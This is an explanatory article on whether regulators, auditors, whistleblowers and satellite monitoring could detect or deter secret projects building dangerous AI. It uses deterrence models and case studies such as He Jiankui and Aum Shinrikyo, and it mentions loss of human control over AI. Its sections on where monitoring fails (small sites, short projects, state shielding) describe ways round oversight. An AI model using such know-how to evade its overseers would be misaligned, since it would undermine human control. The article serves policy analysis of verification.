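# Can scrutiny stop anyone from secretly building dangerous AI?

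## Why might scrutiny be expected to prevent secret AI projects?

A secret AI project is work on an AI system whose existence, abilities or purpose someone deliberately hides from regulators, rivals or the public. Most proposals for limiting dangerous AI depend on outsiders noticing when somebody breaks the limit, so it matters whether anyone could finish such a project unseen. Many people expect that nobody could, or that nobody would try, because the danger is common knowledge, regulators and journalists are watching, exposure would ruin a reputation, and few people have the skills. On this view, scrutiny from regulators, auditors, journalists, researchers, investors and rival governments deters secret projects by making would-be developers expect to lose more than they would gain.

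### What can be secret, and whose secret it might be

The best-known secret technical project is the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, it stayed hidden from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. An AI project could likewise escape the public's notice while a foreign intelligence service reads its files.

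A developer can also hide what its AI can do. In this case everyone knows the company and perhaps the address of its data centre, but outsiders don't know how capable its newest internal model is (a model the company has trained and may use itself but has not released). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that artificial general intelligence will ordinarily arrive this way, with only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff knowing about it. In 2025 the group guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists, and predicted that company leaders would try to lengthen the delay. A laboratory can also keep its purpose secret. It might declare its building, its chips and even its training run, but intend to use the result for something it did not declare.

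Detecting these secrets requires different kinds of monitoring. Satellite images can show a building but not what a model inside it can do, and an auditor who tests a model thoroughly learns nothing about an undeclared second site.

"Dangerous" also needs defining. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list pervasive surveillance, autonomous weapons, misuse by malicious actors and loss of human control among the risks. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a narrower target, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A superintelligence would presumably come from the frontier, the highest level of ability reached at the time, and so from very large computing sites. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon or an attack on a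 power grid might need much less computing power, so an argument that scrutiny would detect a secret superintelligence project could fail for this kind of model.

Four kinds of actor might try to build dangerous AI in secret. Established companies already have the chips, staff and methods, but they also have customers, investors and regulators who can hurt them. Governments can classify a programme, fund it from a secret budget and prosecute anyone who reveals it. Small groups, such as start-ups, criminal gangs or sects, have little money and often little reputation to lose. Individuals have even fewer resources, but a capable engineer can start from open weights, which are published model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify.

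Any secret AI project needs chips, electricity to run them, people who can train a model, and knowledge of the methods. Hardware is the easiest of these for outsiders to count. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Knowledge is much harder to trace, since people can learn a method from a published paper or from one engineer who remembers it.

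### The argument and its sources

The argument is spread across treaty proposals, essays on slowing AI down and work on the economics of crime, and no single text contains all of it. The most complete statement covers only detection and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Critics of its proposed treaty objected that countries would cheat. MIRI answered that audits of chip suppliers, satellite and power analysis, inspections, whistleblowers and checks on how chips are used would together make a large project hard to hide.

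Part of the argument does not depend on detection. Someone who expects a system to kill its maker has no reason to build it, whether or not anyone is watching. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because it is in hardly anyone's interest. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that a government would race for superintelligence only if it believed that winning would bring a decisive military advantage, and that if this belief is right, the race itself raises the risk of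 a war between great powers and of losing control of the system.

How much fear does this take? In one of Grace's toy games, building costs a player 1 unit, a catastrophe costs everyone 10, and a lone builder who escapes catastrophe takes 10 from the other player. At a 50% chance of catastrophe the lone builder expects to lose 1 unit and does better to abstain. With the same payoffs, the sign flips once the builder puts the chance below 45%, and at 10% the builder expects to gain 7. So the danger has to be believed as well as real. The optimistic case is that it will be. The blogger awestover, in *People will try to make ASI*, gives that case to an imagined speaker named Bob, who holds that small catastrophes will come before large ones and that people will then coordinate because nobody wants to die. (A second speaker, Alice, disputes every step.)

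Someone who does not fear an AI system may still fear being caught building it. Grace points to stigma as a restraint that needs no central authority. If enough people came to regard a line of AI research as wrong, others would avoid it even if they didn't share the worry. Companies also have commercial reasons to fear exposure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study of data protection, adds a firm's reputational loss to the fine when calculating whether breaking the rules pays. A company caught hiding a dangerous model could likewise lose customers, staff and investors on top of any legal penalty.

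Scrutiny can prevent secret projects only if it is likely to expose them, and audits are one proposed way to do that. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting AI developers through interviews and reviews of documents, training records and possibly code. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds checks on hardware. Data centres could log what their chips do, and inspectors could re-run a fraction of the logged work on machines that both sides trust. Large training runs also stand out from other work because their chips must exchange so much data with one another. These methods are good at uncovering hidden abilities and purposes at a known site, but they can't be used at an undeclared site until somebody finds it.

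People might reveal a secret AI project. Only a small number of researchers can advance the frontier, so the project has to recruit from a narrow pool, and every recruit is a possible leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to gain confidence that no secret development is under way. Wasil and colleagues propose paying for verified tips and protecting the people who provide them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over many fairly small sites, which gives human sources an advantage over cameras.

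The last reason to expect scrutiny to work is that large data centres are hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says the main difficulty in hiding one is the electricity it needs. It judges that states could probably find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a lower threshold for satellites, which it says reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide, so there are not many sites of that size to watch.

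The argument is strongest when these channels work together, because a project has to escape all of them. Suppose that five independent channels (say, auditors, insiders, satellites, power records and customs data) each have a 20% chance of catching a project. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the hole in another. Assuming independence is generous, though, because a government that controls the site, the grid and the customs office can close several channels at once.

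The scrutiny described in most of these texts differs from the scrutiny that exists today. MIRI's inspectors, chip logs and supplier audits belong to an agreement that states would first have to sign. Someone who argues that scrutiny makes secret projects unlikely today cannot rely on the strength of a treaty regime without showing that current regulators and reporters come close to it.

### When does a secret project pay?

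The argument can be put as a condition on three quantities. Let G be the actor's gain from finishing the project, L the loss if others discover it first, and p the probability that they do. Both G and L are measured against staying within the rules. The actor expects to gain G with probability 1 − p and to lose L with probability p, and so goes ahead if

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

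The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If G is 10 and L is 5, measured in the same units, it is 10/15, or 67%. Scrutiny then deters the actor only if they think the chance of discovery is higher than that. If L is 1, the break-even probability rises to 91%. An actor with little to lose is therefore very hard to deter with scrutiny alone.

Discovery takes time, which makes the length of the project important. The simplest assumption is a constant discovery rate r per year, so that the chance of discovery within T years is

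p = 1 − e^(−rT).

With r = 0.3, the chance of discovery is 26% after one year, 45% after two and 95% after ten. Together, the two formulas imply that a project is worth attempting if it takes less than ln(1 + G/L)/r years. The table shows this limit for a gain of 10 and a discovery rate of 0.3, with a third row for an actor who has a great deal to lose.

| Loss on discovery (L) | Break-even probability | Project pays if it takes less than |
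|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 8.0 years |
| 5 | 67% | 3.7 years |
| 50 | 17% | 0.6 years |

A constant rate is a simplification, since the risk of exposure probably jumps when construction crews arrive or a company starts hiring, and drops in between. However the risk varies, a fast project can stay secret under a level of scrutiny that would expose a slow one. Deterrence also depends on the actor's own estimate of p, so a detection method that nobody knows about may catch a project but cannot deter anyone from starting one.

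The condition also assumes that the project is discovered before completion and that somebody then stops it, so the actor forfeits G. In the classic economic model of crime, from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Unlike the actor who forfeits G, Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted, minus the penalty. For someone indifferent to risk, the offence is then worthwhile whenever G exceeds pL. If G = 10 and L = 5, as before, even certain discovery fails to deter, because the offender ends up 5 ahead. An actor discovered only after finishing the system is in the same position. Punishing that actor may discourage later projects without undoing the finished one.

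In ordinary regulation, even a small chance of being caught can make compliance pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a data-protection study, assumes that a firm saves 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year by ignoring the rules, but faces a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore if the regulator catches and sanctions a breach. Compliance then pays once the joint probability of a breach and a sanction passes 2.9%. Because the penalties are already so large, the study sees the regulator's ability to detect violations as the weak point, and warns that firms will not comply with even a well-drafted law if the regulator is under-resourced. It is hard to imagine losses 35 times the gain for a system that its builder expects to bring a fortune or military dominance.

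*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to frontier AI. Two rival countries have agreed to pause, and either may secretly resume. In Gan's example, which uses assumed payoffs, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 if it goes unanswered. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the advance is worth only 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a country breaks even on average when the chance of timely discovery is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the rival has twelve months to make a useful discovery, monitoring that produces a finding about once every 31 months on average is enough to reach that probability.

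Scrutiny can therefore deter cheating even with a fairly low chance of detection. But a country that cheats anyway, through misjudgement or because its leaders value victory more than leaders in the model do, still succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, monitors would have to make findings about six times as often to hold the chance of a successful secret advance to 10%. Deterrence at the break-even point is a reasonable goal when fining a careless firm, but it is a poor safeguard against a system that might do irreversible harm, because anyone undeterred would still have a two-in-three chance of success.

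### Certainty and severity of punishment

A society that wants to deter an act can raise the chance of catching people or raise the penalty, and criminologists have studied for decades which works better. Judges and police have long thought that the certainty of punishment matters more, but Becker showed that expected-value reasoning alone does not support this view. If the chance of conviction rises by some percentage and the punishment falls by the same percentage, the offender's expected income does not change. The change deters people who like risk, has no effect on people indifferent to it, and makes the offence more attractive to people who dislike it. Becker concluded that if certainty does matter more, offenders must be risk-seekers, at least over the relevant range of punishments. Early statistical work on seven felonies in the United States, which Becker cites, usually found that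 certainty had the larger effect.

Later research with better methods supports the same conclusion. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, a review for economists, reports that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest of Nagin's work from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of getting caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, specifies that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, whatever follows from it. Young people in Florida face much harsher courts from the day they turn 18, yet a careful study of individual crime histories found no significant drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more, cut arrests among those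 with two strikes by about 20%, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

Nagin's explanation bears on the reputation premise. After an arrest, a person can lose friends, family approval and a job before any court has ruled, and these informal losses may exceed the formal sentence. In the terms used above, a large part of L arrives with discovery itself. A known company is in much the same position, since the publicity may do more damage than the fine. But Nagin adds that a certain consequence deters only if it hurts. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people pay. Discovery poses no such threat to an actor that nobody can punish and that does not care about its reputation.

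These studies mostly concern individuals and common crimes, so they may not predict how a defence ministry would behave. Criminologists also measure success by the fall in the number of offences, and would consider a policy very successful if it prevented a fifth of burglaries. Preventing the same share of secret superintelligence projects would leave the rest running, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

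### Where the objections bite

Opponents of the argument have little need to quarrel with the condition itself, because their main objections attack the values that go into it.

State involvement lowers the penalty for exposure (L). No domestic regulator can overrule a determined national leadership, and a classified programme has no customers to lose. State backing can also shelter a company. In a scenario described by the AI Futures Project, a president who first hears of a project from a whistleblower may shut it down, but a president whom the company has already brought in, with a plea to keep the technology from China, will see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then help to suppress the leak or discredit its source, which would lower the chance of exposure (p) as well as L. Foreign rivals remain a threat, but whether they can impose the missing penalty is a separate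 question.

Defectors, who break a rule or norm of restraint that most others keep, raise G. Some want the result more than other people do, for money, power or a cause. Others think the risk is lower, which in Grace's game is enough to turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Other people's restraint can also increase the reward for building, since the lone builder in that game wins only because the other player did not build. And if many actors each judge the danger for themselves, the most optimistic one may end up deciding for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

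The spread of knowledge lowers p. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given ability, which shrinks the site and perhaps the number of people who must keep quiet. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion grants that satellites can easily track today's large sites but warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, which might put such systems within reach of terrorists and other small groups. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by comparing the tasks an enforcement regime must perform. As the required computing power falls, finding hidden capacity becomes intractable first, while inspectors can still supervise known facilities and track new chips.

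Better methods may also shorten the work. At a discovery rate of 0.3 per year, a four-year project has a 70% chance of being exposed, which is just enough to deter an actor who would gain 10 from success and lose 5 from exposure. If the project takes only one year, the chance falls to 26%, and the same actor would go ahead despite the same level of scrutiny.

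## Would everyone who sees the danger hold back?

If people fear an AI system enough, that fear can keep them from building it even without scrutiny. Grace calls the extreme case a "suicide race", in which both players lose everything if either builds, and the builder also pays the cost of building. A rival's project is then no reason to start one's own, since a second project would only add expense. But Grace adds that someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values, and that a builder might create such a system by mistake.

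Few people think death is that certain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They write C for the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. In a simplified version of their model, two equal rivals compete for a prize that only the winner enjoys. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which gives an expected value of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins unless catastrophe strikes, which gives it an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is then the better choice whenever C is below about 2.3. For an actor who puts the risk at 5%, that threshold rises to 9.

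Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than losing a contest would hold back in both cases, but someone who cares mainly about the contest might not. The full model also lets the rivals differ in ability. In one region of the model, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

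Roussel and colleagues think people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter, with over 30,000 signatures, that asked for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as permanent loss of human control. About half or more of the researchers therefore put the chance below 10%, and even at 10%, the lone builder in Grace's game expects a large gain.

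### Why has nobody cloned a person?

Grace also points to history. People have left many feasible technologies alone or pursued them far more slowly than they could have, and human cloning is on her list. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has shown since then that they have cloned a human being. (Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence.)

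Fear played a part, but it was mostly fear for other people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, and a failed attempt to clone a human would hurt the surrogate mother and the child but not the scientist. So the case is weak evidence about whether people avoid what might kill them, and better evidence that stigma deters them.

Law can't be the whole explanation either. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding, and the United States has no federal statute that bans it outright. Weak demand is probably a large part of the explanation. Fertility treatment and donated eggs or sperm already serve most people who want a child, and a clone gives its maker no commercial or military advantage. Grace observes that small obstacles can delay even very useful inventions. For example, Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria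 in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. A modest taboo is enough to stop something that hardly anyone wants, but it may not be enough to stop advanced AI, which is in much greater demand.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who all wish the world well and know that a project might be dangerous can still disagree about whether it is worth the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

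In their model, a project has a true value V*, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N actors estimates that value with a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. An actor wrongly approves a harmful project with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the chance that at least one of the N actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then p is 16%. Four actors are then enough to bring P to about 50%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

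Suppose that each actor has only a 5% chance of judging a dangerous AI project worthwhile. The middle column of the table shows the chance that at least one proceeds. The last column shows that chance if each actor who wants to proceed also needs two partners, perhaps a funder and a chip supplier, and each partner independently has a 20% chance of agreeing.

| Number of actors | Each can act alone | Each needs two partners |
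|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 18% |

Needing collaborators therefore weakens the curse a great deal. Where a project needs everyone's consent, the bias reverses, because the most pessimistic participant can block a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues count this lone veto as a form of the curse too. But the last column understates the real risk, because it assumes that builders pick partners at random. In practice, they look for people who already agree with them, and they may not tell the others what the work is for.

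Correlated judgements also weaken the result. If 100 actors fall into five camps and everyone in a camp thinks alike, there are only five independent judgements, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead drops from 99.4% to 23%. If all 100 think alike, it is 5%. AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their views are surely far from independent. But if they all made the same mistake, they would all go ahead at once.

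Allowing for the curse helps, but may not be enough. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why it helps. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably judged the project harmful, so the actor should doubt their own enthusiasm. In one of the post's examples, 15 actors each judge correctly 75% of the time. A perfectly rational actor who likes the project then has only about a 15% chance of going ahead. By the post's formula, the chance that someone starts a harmful project falls from 99% to 43%, which is a big improvement but still a poor result for rational altruists. A majority vote would bring the chance below 2%, but the actors would have to know about one another and discuss their plans, which somebody running a secret project will not do.

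Scientists have made this kind of collective decision at least once. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the safety problems. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced it with guidelines. These scientists badly wanted the results, so this is a better precedent than cloning. But the pause was short, and they had good reason to expect they could resume.

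Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often keep the problem in check. Many cities could perhaps afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphates, yet it is hard to imagine one doing so against the world's objections. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and says future AI involves all three.

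For AI, N depends on what the project needs. A 2020 survey by Baum, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not have paid for a frontier model. Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence project to need so many resources that only wealthy states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. That would put N nearer 5 than 72 for now, although N will grow if hardware needs fall.

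### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Embryo editing seemed well suited to self-restraint. The profession was small, its leaders discussed the risks in public, and most of them thought it far too early to try the technique in a pregnancy. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, tried it anyway. Cohen (2019) reconstructs the events in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. In January 2017, He told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to do it, and in June he met the first couples. Gene-edited twin girls were born in October 2018.

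He Jiankui doesn't seem to have thought he was breaking the norm. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2017 that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions, and he told a bioethicist, to her astonishment, that he had met them all. The episode looks a lot like the unilateralist's curse, in that one optimist read a cautious rule as permission.

The scientist's publicist later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on before the news broke. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent more than half an hour explaining why the plan was wrong and assumed he had talked his visitor out of it, but the trial was already under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate on the list, wrote that he would rather not be "kept in the loop". If each of the 60 had independently had a 5% chance of going public, there would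 have been a 95% chance that at least one did. Cohen describes no one who did. Either each person was much less likely to speak than that, or they all had similar reasons for staying quiet.

Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, exposed the project after finding an entry that He Jiankui himself had posted in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. Regalado published the story in late November 2018, about 17 months after the first consent meeting and a month after the twins were born. The team had already planned to announce the birth a month or two later.

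He Jiankui soon lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. According to Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, he was convicted only of practising medicine illegally. His embryo editing broke administrative rules, but no Chinese civil or criminal law forbade it at the time. China has since made it a crime. Exposure probably prevented further births, since he had been discussing a clinic with Hainan provincial officials, but it came too late for the twins and for a third child, whose mother was already pregnant.

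The scandal didn't deter everyone. Undark (2026) describes three American start-ups that considered editing embryos for pregnancies. Two have closed, which a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes to money and internal conflict. A reporter who investigated the third, Preventive, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the company has been looking at countries where the practice is legal, possibly the United Arab Emirates. In response to such plans, three scientific and industry bodies repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

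He Jiankui's case shows that a respected expert can hear the objections to dangerous work, repeat them in public and go ahead regardless. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could keep a frontier AI project hidden. He needed a laboratory, access to a fertility clinic and a few colleagues. He also wanted the world to know what he had done, whereas someone who builds an AI system for profit or power may never want to announce it.

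### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that a final war was coming. Visible risk could not deter such a group, because it expected mass death and eventually planned to cause it. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at the time at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In the early 1990s it built a chemical weapons plant at its compound near Mount Fuji, using its status as a registered religious organisation as cover.

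The police had warnings for years. In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the group, along with his wife and baby son. Investigators found an Aum badge in the family's home but did not solve the case until 1995. In June 1994, the group released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute against it, and killed eight people. The police spent months suspecting a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. That July, people living near the group's compound complained of foul smells, and in November the police found traces linked to sarin in the soil there.

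On 1 January 1995 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the soil finding. Aum stopped production and destroyed most of its stock, so publicity did damage the programme. But the police did not raid the compound. In March, after Aum members had kidnapped a Tokyo notary, the police were preparing a raid when Aum learned of the plan. On 20 March it released hastily made sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, apparently to disrupt the investigation. The attack killed 13 people by the usual count and injured thousands. The raids began two days later, the police arrested Asahara in May, and Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018.

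The police delayed partly for legal reasons. They were wary of investigating a registered religion, and until April 1995 no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin. They also took too long to connect a murder, a poisoning and a bad smell. When scrutiny finally intensified, it seems to have hastened the attack. Penalties can't deter a group that already expects to lose everything within days.

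Aum is evidence that people who want a catastrophe can raise money, recruit scientists and keep going for years in a rich country with a capable police force. It is weaker evidence that such a group could build a frontier AI system. A hundred thousand advanced chips cost billions of dollars, probably more than Aum had, and need a large, steady supply of electricity. A small model that helps with a weapon would be a more realistic goal for a successor.

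### People who reject the warning

Far more people deny the danger than welcome it. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no evolved drive to survive. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, so someone who believes this would see holding back as the dangerous choice.

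Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that current language models lack basic abilities that a cat has, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build future systems around objectives and guardrails. He could be right, and someone who accepts his argument can know the same facts about AI risk as a worried researcher and still see no reason to stop.

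A smaller group accepts that AI may displace humanity and doesn't mind. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that succession from humans to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that some individuals want more intelligent AI to replace humanity, because they see this as natural evolution or because they value intelligence far more than human flourishing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, Andreessen and LeCun would put the chance of catastrophe close to zero, while a person who welcomes replacement might agree that the chance is high but give C a low or even negative value. Better evidence of danger could persuade people who think catastrophe is unlikely, but it would do little to change the minds of those who welcome replacement.

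These people state their views openly, and nothing suggests that they are hiding projects. They have little reason to, since nobody forbids the work they favour. Under a ban, fear of the technology would not restrain anyone who shares their beliefs, so only the penalty and the chance of getting caught could deter them.

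## Does the fear of a damaged reputation restrain companies?

A damaged reputation harms an established company mainly through the people it does business with. Customers buy less or insist on lower prices, lenders charge more interest, suppliers want stricter contracts, and good staff leave. If the company is listed, economists can estimate the total loss from the fall in its share price, because investors mark down the shares as soon as they expect these losses.

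A damaged reputation can cost a company far more than legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 firms that US federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. On average, a firm lost 38% of its market value when the news came out. Part of that fall corrected a price that false accounts had inflated, and part reflected the fines and lawsuits that investors expected. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted both and attributed the rest, two-thirds of the fall, to lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher costs of contracts and finance. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

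When a firm was exposed for inflating its value, it lost each inflated dollar plus another $3.08, of which $0.36 was for legal penalties and $2.71 for lost reputation. If the inflated dollar counts as the gain G and the further loss as L, cheating pays when the chance of exposure is below G/(G + L). That threshold is 1/1.36, or 74%, with legal penalties alone, and falls to 1/4.08, or about 25%, once lost reputation is included.

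Some firms cheated despite the threat to their reputations. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly put the chance of getting caught at 40% or more, which should have been enough to deter these firms. One likely reason it didn't is that managers decide whether to cheat, while shareholders bear most of the loss. The researchers' sample contains only firms that the authorities caught, so we can't tell from it how many others stayed honest for fear of disgrace.

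Pollution gives a very different result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that share prices fell after news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, they used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured returns over two days around the first press report. They had documented fines for only 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on newer cases, and found no significant reputational penalty on average in either.

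The likely explanation is that markets punish harm to a firm's partners more than harm to outsiders. A company that falsifies its accounts has lied to the people who decide whether to lend to it or buy from it, and they respond by changing their terms. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may be furious, but most have no contract with it to cancel. In the accounting study, reputational losses were also larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that partners must take on trust. But the two offences also differ in that false accounts cast doubt on every other number a firm has published.

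### Whom would a secret AI project harm?

Most of the danger from a secret AI project would fall on outsiders, as it does with pollution. But the company might also deceive its business partners, by assuring investors that it had no such project or by training the system on data that customers had forbidden it to use. Exposure could then damage its reputation as much as false accounts would. However, a company can also hide an internal model from regulators and the public without cheating anyone who does business with it. Its share price could even rise if investors learned that its best model was far ahead of its rivals'.

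A global catastrophe would harm customers and investors too, but they could not punish the company until it was too late. Employees are a partial exception, because some care about harm to strangers and can leave before it happens.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example of this pattern when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Markets and courts punish companies heavily for hiding serious risks from investors, but disclosing a risk that mostly threatens other people did not prevent a record share sale.

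### How competition weakens the incentive

Three researchers then at OpenAI analysed these incentives before AI companies had much revenue to protect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names three outside pressures that push companies towards safety: customers, liability law and regulation. Customers will pay less for an unsafe product only if they can tell it is unsafe, but few can judge a complex AI model, and the company may misjudge it too. A court can make a company pay only what it owns, which limits the company's expected loss from a catastrophe, however many people are harmed. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

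All three pressures are weaker still for a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI advances in sudden leaps, a system might be valuable mainly because its owner can use it to undermine competitors or seize resources. Market feedback would then have little influence on how the company builds it. If a company uses a model only internally, no customer can refuse to buy it.

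Competition makes matters worse. If one company cuts back on safety testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut back too. They all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, companies keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also race to market, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive enough to keep them from cutting safety that far.

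Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that it may not, since companies that enter later can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible but useful as a worst case.

### What happened to the voluntary promises?

Voluntary safety commitments are a good test of whether reputation restrains companies, because little else enforces them. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight such commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. Some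 of them may have had excellent security without disclosing it, but customers and journalists, like the researchers, can't tell which ones did.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. If a poor reputation for safety did companies serious harm, at least one would probably have done more to earn a better grade.

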